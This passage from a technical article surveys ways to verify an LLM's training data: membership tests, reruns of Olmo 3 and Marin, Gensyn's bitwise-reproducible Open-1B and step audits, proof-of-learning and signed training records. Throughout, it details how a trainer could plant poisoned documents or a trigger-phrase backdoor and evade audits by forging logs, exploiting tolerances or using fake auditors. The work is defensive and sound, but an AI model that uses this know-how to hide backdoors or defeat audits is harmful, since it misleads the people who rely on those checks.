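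A very low p-value is good evidence that the model trained on the declared data in roughly the declared order, but it does not rule out training on other data as well. The fine-tuned models passed even though other people had trained them further on other data, and an early version of Olmo 7B still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ after training on another 544 billion tokens. A few hundred undeclared documents would not visibly change the correlation.

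### When a test finds nothing

A trainer accused of using a book might offer a negative membership test as a defence. If the book would have been used only once in training, a negative result is almost no evidence that it wasn't used. The best test in the table misses 91.2% of documents seen once, so if the probability that the trainer used the book was 50% beforehand, a negative result lowers it only to 48%. If the book would have been used eight times, a negative result would lower the probability to about 17%, but the verifier doesn't know how often a trainer would have used it. Negative results for a whole collection are stronger evidence, though the detection rates measured on Olmo 2 may not apply to another model.

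The trace also fades as training continues. Documents that entered the Olmo 2 experiment during the first 4,000 of its 23,852 steps kept at most 21% of their original effect by the end. Testing a checkpoint from soon after the suspected use would give a better chance of detecting the text, and the memorisation check that Choi and colleagues propose for training records relies on the same fading. However, 89% of the average effect that remained after pretraining survived Ai2's full post-training.

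A claim that a text was excluded from training can also be true but misleading. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text the trainer never used may still overlap heavily with the training data, and that a paraphrase can preserve the content without matching the original string. A trainer could rewrite the questions of an exam, train on the new version, and truthfully say that the originals were not in the corpus. A change of format also weakens the evidence. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the source code of scientific papers and tested the text of the finished PDFs, the effect was about a third as large.

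None of these tests can establish completeness, because a verifier can test only texts they already have. This may be a bigger obstacle than the statistics. If someone planted 250 documents and the model saw each of them once, a verifier with those documents, 250 well-matched unseen ones and a close reference model could probably detect the planted documents as a collection. But the verifier would first have to know which documents to test.

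## Training the model again from its published recipe

A verifier with enough money can follow the published recipe from the beginning and check whether it produces the same model, which is more direct than testing the finished weights. Only fully open models allow this, and it costs about as much as the original training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. At the same speed, the first phase of training Olmo 3 7B would cost somewhat less than half a million dollars.

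### What the verifier needs

Hatta lists what determines a trained model, from the training code down to the chips and their drivers. For a language model, the verifier needs at least:

- the exact training text, after all filtering and repetition, in the order the model read it;
- the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens;
- the version of the training code and of the libraries it uses;
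- the settings for every part of the run, such as the batch size and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update;
- the random seed and the starting weights.

Ai2 comes closest to publishing all of this. With its first model, described in *OLMo* (2024), it released tools for rebuilding the data order and seeing which text the model read at each step. For Olmo 3 it released the training mixes, code, logs and all intermediate checkpoints. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, a guide to Google's training software, explains how an outsider can rebuild the input:

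1. Download the files on Ai2's list, which hold the text already converted to token numbers.
2. Cut the stream of tokens into sequences of 8,192.
3. Shuffle the sequences with a fixed seed, so that the seed and the step number determine what each machine reads.
4. Ignore the loss on any sequence in which a short run of tokens repeats 32 times or more.

A verifier should decode the token files and compare them with the readable corpus, because the model trains on the numbers in those files. The seed reproduces Ai2's data order only if the new software generates the same shuffle from it.

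| Family | Data and order | Code and weights | A difficulty for a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Training mixes as token files, shuffled with a seed | Code, settings, logs and checkpoints from step 0 | Ai2 joined two learning-rate schedules |
| Apertus 1.5 | Every dataset with its version | Code and intermediate checkpoints | It starts from Apertus 1.0, which trained on 15 trillion tokens |
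| Marin | A registry of sources and the code that processes them | Code, weights and a history of each run | The team changed the recipe during training |
| Pythia | A public corpus and its training order | Code and checkpoints | The documentation of one model names the wrong version of the corpus |

Marin is an open project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), usually just one person kept the run going. A list of final settings is not enough to repeat Marin's training, because the project made changes during its runs. In the 32-billion-parameter run, Marin cut the batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 at step 18,500, because the number of available chips had changed, and restored it at step 21,010. In the earlier 8-billion-parameter run, Marin kept adding new data and techniques during training.

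The data for a newer Marin run would be even harder to rebuild. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team started with 152 datasets, removed duplicates and exam answers, and sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team then used about 1,000 small training runs to decide how often to sample each group. The code is public, but a verifier who got one of these stages slightly wrong would train on a different corpus.

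### Why an honest rerun gives different weights

Even with every item on the list, the verifier will usually get different weights, because computers round numbers. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers that fit this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect, and the result of a sum depends on its order:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

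Every training step requires an enormous number of additions. A chip divides a long sum among many small processors and combines their partial results. Changing the type of chip, the number of chips or the software version may change how the sum is divided, and so how it is rounded.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time, even though it does the work in parallel. Results can differ between runs on a single machine when an operation adds each partial result as soon as it is ready, because the order of addition then depends on which processor finishes first.

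In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how far such differences grow. They repeated training runs from DataDecide, a collection of small open models. The released checkpoints came without training settings, so they recovered the settings from Ai2's scripts. They could not match the GPU type or the exact library versions.

For each released run that was checked, one seed reproduced every starting weight exactly, while the other seeds tried matched only the weights that always start at 1. This check needs no training, so it is worth doing even if the verifier can't afford a rerun. A match shows that the published starting weights are fresh random numbers and not a copy of an undisclosed model, but the trainer could still have started the real run from different weights.

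Training runs that started from identical weights and used the same seed, code and settings had different weights after one step. Chang and colleagues measured the gap by treating each set of weights as a vector and dividing the distance between the two vectors by the length of one of them. The gap was 0.0000025 after the first step and about 0.02 after the hundredth. When they repeated the full 69,369-step run of a billion-parameter model, the gap between their final weights and the released ones was 1.34.

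For two sets of weights of equal length, the gap is

d = √(2 · (1 − c)),

where c is the cosine of the angle between them. Unrelated weights have a c of about 0 and a d of about 1.41. Released DataDecide runs with different seeds ended 1.42 apart, so the rerun was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed. A second rerun on the same type of GPU as the first ended 1.32 away from it, so most of the drift would have happened without any change of hardware.

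Ai2 had a similar result when it repeated the first 37,000 steps of its own OLMo 2 1B from the original starting checkpoint. It warns in *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* that the new checkpoints are not identical to those of the original run.

Average performance drifts much less. After step 10,000, both DataDecide reruns stayed within 0.011 of the three released runs' average loss on held-out text (text kept out of training). A verifier therefore has to compare averages, but even these need a generous tolerance. In a test with a smaller model, Chang and colleagues decided beforehand that perplexity on each of 11 held-out sets should be within 1% of the original. One set was off by 4.7% partway through training, and the largest difference at the end was 2.0%. Early in training, two of their own runs with the same seed differed by at least as much, so a verifier who enforced the 1% limit would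 have accused an honest trainer.

### Google's copy of Olmo 3 7B

*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these reruns. Ai2 had trained the model on GPUs with PyTorch software, while the Google engineers used Google's own TPU chips and MaxText software. They repeated the whole first phase of pretraining, about 5.93 trillion tokens in 1.41 million steps, and then the second phase. They report that the copy followed Ai2's published loss curve to the end of the first phase and matched the original on held-out measures.

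The team began with Ai2's starting weights, converted to their own format. Before training, the two versions' most likely next token matched only 98.75% of the time at the full context length, because the software rounded differently. A rerun that uses the trainer's starting weights would also keep anything hidden in them. The team partly addressed this by training a second copy from its own random starting weights for about 50,000 steps, 3.5% of the run. Its training loss was slightly lower than Ai2's.

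At one point the main copy seemed to outperform the original, but held-out tests showed that a bug in the data loader had let it memorize text. When a loader repeats text, the training loss falls without the model getting any better, so anyone judging a rerun by its training curve alone could mistake memorization for improvement.

Amirkhanyan and colleagues list two changes to the recipe. They used one smooth learning-rate schedule instead of the two that Ai2 had joined together, and they used the publicly released data mix. The second change is odd because it suggests that Ai2's own run used something slightly different, whereas Ettinger and colleagues describe the released mixes as the actual tokens used in training. Google's software takes its files from a list called OLMo-mix-0925-official, while Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* directs readers who want the training data to a dataset called dolma3_mix-6T-1025,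 but these names don't show whether the contents differ. Any difference may be trivial, such as a corrected file, but it would bear directly on the claim that the released data is complete, and the match could not show whether one exists.

The copy also stops before the long-document phase and post-training. The team has written recipes for both but has not run them. The purpose was to test Google's software, not to audit the model independently, and the post lists the Ai2 team among its authors.

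### What a match shows

If the retrained model matches the original, the declared recipe is sufficient to produce a model of this kind, which rules out some large deceptions. If a trainer published a mediocre corpus but used a much better one, the copy would probably do worse than the original. A rerun could also expose a trainer who secretly included many copies of exam answers. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, planted such answers in a training corpus and found that 144 repetitions raised the score on those questions by 19 percentage points. Four repetitions raised it by only about one point, which a verifier could easily mistake for ordinary variation between runs.

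A matching loss curve doesn't show that the trainer followed the recipe, because other recipes can produce the same curve. Google's engineers changed a central part of the model, replacing 32 attention heads with 16 that were twice as wide, and the loss curve still matched the original's for the 120 billion tokens they tested. A small change in the data is therefore also unlikely to show up in the loss curve.

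Bordt and Pawelczyk come close to testing this directly. They retrained OLMo 2 1B on 210 billion tokens in the original order, but altered 3.7 billion of them (1.8%) to run ten experiments at once. One experiment successfully planted a backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt after a trigger phrase. The held-out loss curves of the altered and original models were almost indistinguishable, and their training losses rose and fell together. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the original model scored 55.51% and the altered model 55.15%. Each score has a sampling error of about half a point, so this difference would not have aroused suspicion.

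That experiment altered nearly 9,000 times as much text as 250 poisoned documents of the length Souly and colleagues used would contain. If the larger change barely moved the averages, the smaller one has practically no chance of showing up in them.

A rare trigger barely changes the average loss on held-out passages. If a fraction f of the passages contains the trigger, and the trigger raises the loss on those passages by Δ, the average loss rises by f · Δ. If Δ is 3, enough to raise perplexity from 10 to about 200, the trigger would have to occur in one of every 300 passages to move the average by 0.01, which is roughly the variation among the DataDecide runs, and an attacker would choose a phrase that occurs in none of the passages.

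The log of the original run gives the verifier a slightly better chance, because it records the loss at individual steps. A batch in the Olmo 3 7B run held about 4.2 million tokens, so one undeclared document of 1,680 tokens would make up 0.04% of it. Even if the loss on those tokens were 5 higher than usual, as it might be for gibberish, the loss for that step would rise by only 0.002. If all 250 documents were in one batch, the rise would be about 0.5, and a verifier who reran the training in the same order might notice a spike in the original that the rerun lacked. But large runs often have spikes for other reasons, as Marin's 32-billion-parameter run did, and documents in ordinary prose might not cause one. The trainer also supplies the log and could smooth it.

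The averages would therefore match about equally well whether or not the trainer had added the documents, so a match would be little evidence either way. Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt wouldn't solve the problem, because honest runs also differ and the verifier would still have to guess the trigger.

A rerun is more useful to a verifier who already suspects particular documents. A copy trained only on the declared text can serve as the reference model in a membership test, as a similar run did for Banaei and colleagues. A much shorter rerun is more promising for a verifier who has no particular documents in mind. Rounding had moved the DataDecide weights by only a few millionths after one step, so a short rerun from a published checkpoint drifts far less than a full one, and not at all if both runs do the arithmetic in exactly the same order.

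## Replaying single training steps bit for bit

A verifier who repeats a training step with exactly the same arithmetic gets the same weights, and can compare hashes instead of averages. Programmers already check ordinary software this way. As Hatta explains, Debian and several other projects set up their tools so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical program. If the copy on the project's server differs, it didn't come from that source code alone.

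Gensyn released Open-1B in September 2026 to make the same kind of check possible for a language model. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine and software, and bitwise reproducible if it gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. PyTorch and similar software offer a deterministic mode, but most verifiers need bitwise reproducibility because few own a copy of the trainer's cluster.

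### Removing the sources of variation

Chips differ even in how they add four numbers. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the list (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), entry by entry, and added the products. The correct answer is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 chip returned 0.0020, and its L40S chip returned 0.

Gensyn's RepOps library performs mathematical operations that return the same bits on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It adds numbers in the same fixed order on all of them, even where another order would be faster on a particular chip. Gensyn also trained the model's main layers with 8-bit whole numbers. Sums of whole numbers need no rounding, so they come out the same in any order.

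Chips can also calculate a × b + c in two ways, rounding either once at the end or twice, first the product and then the sum. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088, so rounding once gives 0.00880. Rounding the product first gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. Compilers choose between the two methods on their own, but RepOps always makes the chip round twice.

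Apple's GPUs also replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. RepOps sets them to zero everywhere to match the least capable hardware. Division can also vary in the last bit, because some software divides by 6 and some multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6, so Gensyn computes every average in the replay by multiplication.

Chips from different manufacturers can draw different random numbers from the same seed, because each manufacturer has its own generator. RepOps calculates the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so any machine can find the millionth number without producing the ones before it, however it divides the work. Open-1B's starting weights come from this generator.

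The order of the training text must not depend on the number of GPUs either. Gensyn's data loader makes seeded choices about which source supplies the next document, the order of the files within each source, and the order of the documents within each file. It joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, one more than the model reads at once, because the last token is only predicted. With R GPUs, GPU r reads every window whose number leaves a remainder of r when divided by R. Each step therefore uses the same windows whatever the value of R, although different GPUs may read them.

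Finally, the GPUs must combine their gradients, the lists of changes that each one calculates for the weights. NVIDIA's standard communication software picks the order of addition to suit the cluster. Gensyn instead had the eight GPUs in each machine exchange their gradients first and then add them in order of GPU number. The six machines then combined their totals in pairs, as ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6). A single computer can later repeat the additions in the same order.

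### Auditing one step

Suppose a verifier picks step 40,001. The audit goes as follows:

1. Load the checkpoint from step 40,000. It contains the weights, two running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, and the position in the data stream. For a model with 1.61 billion parameters, this should take about 16 gigabytes.
2. Rebuild the batch from the published corpus and the seed. At this stage of training, a batch has 1,152 windows.
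3. Compute the gradient for the 24 windows that GPU 1 handled, then for GPU 2's, and so on up to GPU 48, adding the results in the cluster's order.
4. Update the weights with the published settings.
5. Hash the batch, the gradient and the new state, and compare them with the hashes that Gensyn published for step 40,001.

The replay has to follow the run's exceptions too. Gensyn's software skipped ten updates after two batches produced unusually large gradients.

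This check is far more sensitive than comparing loss curves, because changing a single token changes the hash. Exact comparison also prevents a kind of forgery that earlier methods allowed. Those methods accepted weights that were close enough, because they had to tolerate rounding errors. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) point out in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that a dishonest trainer can use this tolerance to forge the records being checked.

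A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because the verifier may have the wrong software version or a faulty memory chip, or the original cluster may have made an error. But anyone else can replay the same step and see which result they get.

### What the run cost

Training Open-1B on its 400 billion tokens took 29.5 days on 48 H100 chips in six machines, of which 27.8 days were actual training. On the same machines, an ordinary PyTorch version of the model processed 1.14 million tokens per second, while Gensyn's reproducible version processed 217,000, making it 5.2 times slower. On a single machine, it was 6.8 times slower.

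Neither figure includes the hashing that makes the audit possible. Gensyn hashed the full state at every step, which added about six seconds per step and cut the speed to 169,000 tokens per second. This made the released run closer to seven times slower than PyTorch. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Ai2 used for Olmo 3, the 27.8-day run would cost about $64,000, compared with about $9,000 for PyTorch. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of the hashing overhead by moving that work onto the GPUs.

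Open-1B is also somewhat worse than a PyTorch version that Gensyn trained on the same data in the same order, using a standard 16-bit number format. By the end of training, Open-1B's loss was about 0.2 higher, which makes its perplexity about 22% higher. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the gap to Open-1B's 8-bit numbers, which they chose for speed. Their reproducible operations also work with 16-bit numbers, but on six machines that version was about 1.7 times slower still.

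The slow speed also limited how much text Gensyn could train on. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, while Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, which trained on ten times as many tokens, averaged 31.9. A community project with a fixed budget would have to accept a weaker model to get one that outsiders can check.

### How many steps to replay

Few verifiers will replay all 80,957 steps, so they might sample some at random. If the trainer adds undeclared text to one step, the verifier will catch it only if the sample includes that step. Later steps will pass the audit because they start from the altered weights and use only the declared data.

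If the verifier replays each step with probability p, and k steps are false, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Share of steps replayed (p) | 1 false step | 4 false steps | 50 false steps | 250 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 39% | 92% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% |
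| 50% | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Replaying a 1% sample of training steps would probably catch a trainer who scattered 250 poisoned documents over the run, but it would have only a 1% chance if the trainer put them all into one step.

A backdoor packed together like this may need more text. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, it needed about four whole batches. But replaying a 1% sample of training steps would still miss all four false steps 96% of the time.

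A trainer could privately train a second copy of the model on any data they liked, then replace the original run's weights with that copy's between two steps, without poisoning a batch. All the influence of the private training would enter through one false step. The published checkpoints might show a suspicious jump in the weights, but a light fine-tune could keep the jump small. The chance of detecting one false step by replay equals the share of steps replayed, so a verifier who wants to be 95% sure of catching it has to replay 95% of the run.

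Checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so to reach step 40,050, a verifier has to start from the checkpoint at step 40,000 and replay the 49 steps in between. Picking 1% of the steps individually would therefore mean replaying a large part of the run. Picking whole segments between checkpoints takes less compute. The run has 810 of these segments, and 250 documents scattered at random would fall in about 215 of them. Replaying 1% of the segments would then include at least one of the documents about 88% of the time.

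Replaying a sample of training segments works only if the trainer can't predict which ones will be chosen, so the verifier should choose them after the trainer has published all the hashes.

### Covering every step

If every segment passes, the whole run is confirmed. The verifier first checks that the seed produces the published starting weights. The first segment starts from those weights, and each later segment starts from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, until the last one ends at the released model. The segments can be replayed in any order and on different machines. A full set of passing segments establishes the completeness claim for pretraining, D* = D, which none of the earlier checks could do.

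Based on Gensyn's own speed measurements, one H100 should process about 5,300 tokens per second without hashing. At that speed, a typical step would take about 15 minutes and a segment of 100 steps about a day. Replaying the full run on one chip would take about 2.4 years and cost about $42,000 at $2 per hour. This is far too much for most individuals, but 810 people, each with access to an H100, could finish in a day or two. Gensyn's audit software also runs on consumer GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors, but these would take longer.

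Larger models would be harder to audit. If the same slowdown applied to the first phase of Olmo 3 7B, training that phase reproducibly would cost $2 million to $3 million, and auditing every step would cost about as much again.

Donaghy and colleagues propose sharing the work among many independent auditors, who each certify some of the steps. The auditors would need a common list of unchecked segments, because if they picked segments at random, about 37% would still be unchecked after 810 audits, and covering them all would take about 5,900 audits on average.

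Sharing the work also brings back the problem of trust, because a dishonest trainer could register as an auditor under several names and certify the false step. False certificates are more dangerous than false alarms, because others can quickly disprove a false alarm but have no reason to repeat a step that has passed. One remedy is to randomly assign several auditors to each segment. If a fifth of the auditors worked for the trainer and each segment had three auditors, the chance that all three on the false segment were dishonest would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, but the auditors would have to do three times as much work. A cautious verifier can also replay some segments personally, but that adds little protection against a single false step.

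### Settling a disagreement

An auditor who reports a mismatch may be wrong or lying. Someone could settle the matter by repeating the whole segment, but Gensyn had already developed a method that takes less computation. The company wanted to run a market in which people pay strangers to train models, and it needed a way to check the strangers' work. Gensyn's *Verde* rules out having a trusted party repeat every task because that would cost too much.

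Verde uses refereed delegation. Two parties do the same computation, and a referee steps in only if their results differ. For a training run, the dispute would go roughly like this:

1. Both parties give the referee a hash of the model's state halfway through the run. If the hashes agree, the disagreement began later. If they differ, it began earlier.
2. The referee keeps halving the remaining range until one step is left. The parties agree about the state before this step and disagree about the state after it.
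3. They do the same within the step, comparing hashes of the results of individual operations, until they find one operation with agreed inputs and disputed output.
4. The referee checks the inputs against the agreed hash, recomputes that one operation, and rules against whoever gave the wrong result.

Halving the range 17 times is enough to find one step among 80,957. If that step contained a million operations, 20 more halvings would find the right operation. The referee might then have to do only a single matrix multiplication, which takes an ordinary computer moments. With Open-1B the search would be shorter, because Gensyn has already published its hash for every step.

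The method relies on bitwise reproducible arithmetic. Without it, two honest parties with different chips would disagree at the first rounding difference, and the referee couldn't tell who was right because its own chip might give a third answer.

The ruling is reliable as long as one of the two parties is honest. If nobody honest replays the false step, there is no dispute and the referee never acts. Verde therefore reduces the computation needed to judge an audit, but not the number of steps that somebody has to replay.

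### What outsiders have checked so far

There seems to be no public count of the steps that outsiders have audited. Donaghy and colleagues describe the audit software and the plan for collective auditing but report no results from either. Their evidence comes from restarts during training. Engineering problems interrupted the run, so Gensyn completed it in seven parts, each starting from a saved checkpoint. The software repeated some steps after each restart, and the team compared the new hashes with the old ones. The test is useful, but Gensyn ran it itself on its own cluster.

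Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, point out that Gensyn claims its results hold for any number of devices but reports no replay on a different number. Every outside auditor will need such a replay, using one device to repeat the work of 48. The design gives good reason to expect a match, and anyone with a suitable computer could test this on one segment, but no outsider has yet published an audit of Open-1B.

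The auditors also depend on Gensyn's software. Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps proprietary. Gensyn's documentation for a related product, which uses the same operations to run finished models reproducibly, says that some components are closed and come from the company's servers under its own licence. The auditors would then be checking Gensyn's model with a Gensyn program that they can't fully read. A dishonest company could write such a program to report a match at a particular step regardless of the actual result. An independent library that followed the same rules would remove this worry, and the published description of those rules would help someone write one.

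Verifiers also need the right version of the software. Gensyn's update to the related product changed the exact output of one operation, so some records from earlier versions no longer reproduce. The company tells users to check old records with a compatible old version. Anyone who wants to audit Open-1B in five years will need a copy of the original software.

Gensyn released Open-1B as a base model, so there is no post-training to audit. The method should extend to fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples, which uses the same kind of step. Reinforcement learning is harder because usually one program generates the model's training text and another does the training, and an auditor would have to reproduce both. Rhyner and colleagues note that the two programs often calculate different probabilities for the same words.

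Gensyn's related product can reproduce text from models of up to 72 billion parameters, so part of what an auditor would need already exists. If the model used outside tools during training, such as a search engine, the trainer would also have to save every result, because repeating a search later could give a different one.

### Cheaper ways to get identical results

The high cost of Open-1B may not last. Rhyner and colleagues reproduce training without fixing the order of addition. They use a 4-bit number format, whose values have so few digits that the chip can often add thousands of products without rounding. In that case every order gives the same answer. If the products are whole-number multiples aₖbₖ of some common unit, it is enough that

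Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴,

because the chip's 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to that size exactly. For 99.2% of the matrix results in one training run, the sums were small enough to meet this kind of limit. CertiSum, their software, uses quick estimates to confirm this where it can, and calculates the other results by a slower exact method.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on AMD chips and on NVIDIA chips and got identical weights. On the AMD chips, the results also stayed the same when they divided the work among the GPUs differently. With larger batches of text, CertiSum took 12% to 61% longer per step than ordinary 4-bit training but was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training. If this holds up over a full run, most of Open-1B's slowdown is avoidable. But 200 steps is only 0.25% of the length of Open-1B's run, and the method works only for models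 trained in this 4-bit format.

Other researchers leave the trainer's arithmetic alone and try to reproduce it afterwards. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer round intermediate results and record how each one was rounded, so that an auditor with a different chip can round the same way. Badash and colleagues object that these records take up a lot of storage. Their program, Hawkeye, imitates NVIDIA's chips on an ordinary processor. They fed the chips chosen numbers to find out in what order each one adds and where it rounds, then copied that behaviour in software. Hawkeye reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly in every test, across three generations of NVIDIA chips and three number formats.

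With this approach, the trainer keeps the fast standard operations and the auditor does the extra work. So far it covers only matrix multiplication. To replay a whole step, an auditor would also have to reproduce every other operation and the order in which the GPUs combined their gradients. With ordinary training software, that order can vary between runs. A trainer who wants an exact audit therefore still has to prepare for it before training starts, and the makers of Olmo 3, Apertus and Marin did not.

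## Checking a trainer's sealed record of the run

Without changing how the chips do arithmetic, a trainer can prepare for an audit by keeping a training record, which is a log, made during training, of commitments to the data, weights and settings. Once the trainer publishes the commitments, nobody can rewrite the log unnoticed, and a verifier can recompute parts of the run and compare the results with the log.

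### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed such a record for ownership disputes, in which two parties both claim to have trained a model. The real trainer should be able to show the steps that led to it. During training, the trainer saves:

- the weights, every k steps;
- a list of the data used in each step;
- a hash of that data;
- the settings, such as the learning rate.

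The verifier begins with the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, the verifier runs a statistical test to check whether they fit the distribution named in the settings. Weights fail this test soon after training begins. In experiments with two small image models, one failed after seven steps on average and the other after a single step. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own record, and so on back to a random start.

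The verifier then looks for the largest jumps between saved weights, because a forger who takes shortcuts would probably have to make big ones. For each jump, the verifier loads the saved weights Wₜ, repeats the next k steps with the listed data, and accepts the result W′ if

d(W′, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ,

where d is the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance for rounding. The stretches have to be short because rounding errors grow. For one of the image models, repeating a single step gave an error of 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating the whole run gave an error of 95.5%.

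In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a public trust that would license web data to AI companies and use the same record, through proof-of-learning, to check that a company had trained on no other data. They noted that a company could pass the check, train the model further on private data, and deploy that version. If the model is downloadable, a verifier can detect this by comparing the released weights with the last ones in the record.

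The tolerance δ is harder to fix. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that a forger can exploit it, because each recorded stretch only has to end close enough to what the verifier computes. A forger who knows that the verifier checks the stretches with the largest jumps can also make those honest and invent the rest. The team, which included all seven researchers behind the original proposal, found that tying the tolerance to the size of each update stopped every attack they knew of, but they could not prove that it would stop others.

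A check with a loose tolerance might also miss a few poisoned documents in an otherwise honest run, if those documents change the weights less than rounding error does over the same part of training.

### A seed that depends on the data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call a proof of training data. It is a procedure that satisfies two conditions:

- P(accept), when the trainer declares the true data, is at least 1 − a;
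- P(reject), when the trainer declares some D ≠ D*, is at least 1 − b,

where a and b are far below one half. Proof-of-learning only has to stop forgeries that cost less than honest training, since its purpose is to prove that someone did the work. The second condition here covers every forgery that is computationally feasible, including expensive ones. That suits the problem better, because someone hiding a backdoor may be willing to spend more than an honest trainer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests don't provably meet the standard.

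A trainer who controls the randomness in a run can invent a false training history for a finished model. The crudest way is to claim that the finished weights were the starting weights, which leaves no training to explain. A more careful forger would pick starting weights that look random but are close to the finished ones. A trainer who knows the current weights can also write or order documents so that the next update moves the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work that manipulated training just by reordering ordinary data.

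Their remedy is to derive the random seed from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the documents, H is a hash function, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses so that runs on the same data can differ. Public software turns s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in any document changes both completely, so the trainer can't tailor a document to the weights the model will have when it trains on that document. The trainer can still try different values of r, but can't predict what each will produce.

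Open-1B's seed, 42, was not derived from its corpus, so a trainer could work out the data order first and edit the documents afterwards. For projects like Marin, which added data during a run, Choi and colleagues suggest deriving a new seed from each new dataset before training on it.

### Traces of the most recent batches

The verifier also needs a cheap way to tell whether each checkpoint really came from the declared data. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly overfits to the text it has just seen. For a document d and weights W, they define

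M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

In GPT-2 and in Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, M was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document, then declined. The useful quantity is the jump in M from one checkpoint to the next.

To test the order of the data, the verifier samples documents from one segment of the run and counts how many have a jump above the median for the whole training set. If the declared order is false, about half will. The probability of getting 560 or more out of 1,000 by chance is less than 1 in 10,000.

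The verifier can use a similar count to estimate the most declared data the trainer could have skipped. The verifier first finds the level below which 10% of held-out documents fall. Skipped documents should fall below it just as often, so if the trainer skipped a fraction κ of the segment, at least κ × 10% of the sample should be below that level. If only 2% of the sample is, the trainer skipped no more than about 20% of the segment. When the team removed 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, this test distinguished even the 5% removal from an honest run.

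The method also detected two crude forgeries. In one, the team joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, and the traces of earlier text stopped at the join. In the other, they made fake checkpoints by averaging two real ones, and these lacked the usual peak.

These checks take little compute. Each sampled document requires about four loss calculations, each using a third as much compute as training on it, so testing 1% of the data takes 4 × 1/3 × 1%, or about 1.3%, of the training compute. Retraining any suspicious segments takes additional compute.

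This test can miss added data, as it did when the team trained GPT-2 with undeclared text. Added text may make the weights move unusually far in one segment, but a trainer can cancel that signal by skipping some declared text at the same time. Retraining exposed the additions, but the smallest was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as 250 poisoned documents. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

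### Training Witnesses

Catching small additions requires exact recomputation at many points in a run, and storing the checkpoints for that is expensive. Open-1B's full state takes about 16 gigabytes, so saving it after every step would have taken 1.3 petabytes. Liu and Sharma avoid the storage by replaying random steps during training, while the data and state are still at hand. Their system, Training Witnesses, has three parties:

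- The trainer may lie and controls the training code, data, memory and storage.
- The prover is a program that runs beside the training code and writes the record.
- The verifier has the starting weights and checks the record later.

Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer may work together with any part of the prover except the attestor. The security of the record depends on this small component, which holds the signing keys and checks that nobody has altered the rest of the software.

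The record opens with hashes of the starting weights and of the program that performs a training step. The prover also measures the size of that program, because a trainer could otherwise hide training text inside the code. Each step then adds an entry:

1. The prover commits to the current weights, the running averages that the training software keeps for them, and the next batch.
2. The training software updates the weights, and the prover commits to the result.
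3. The prover derives a random number from the entry so far. The number determines whether to check this step.
4. If so, the prover restores the earlier state, repeats the step with the declared program, and compares the results.
5. The attestor signs the entry, which includes a hash of the previous one, and replaces its signing key.

Removing or altering an entry later breaks the chain. The trainer can't limit its cheating to unchecked steps, because the random number is drawn after the trainer commits to the result. The verifier also allows one attempt per run and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Without this rule, a trainer with 250 false steps could keep restarting until it passed, which would happen about once in 12 attempts if the prover checked 1% of steps.

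#### How the projection fixes the weights

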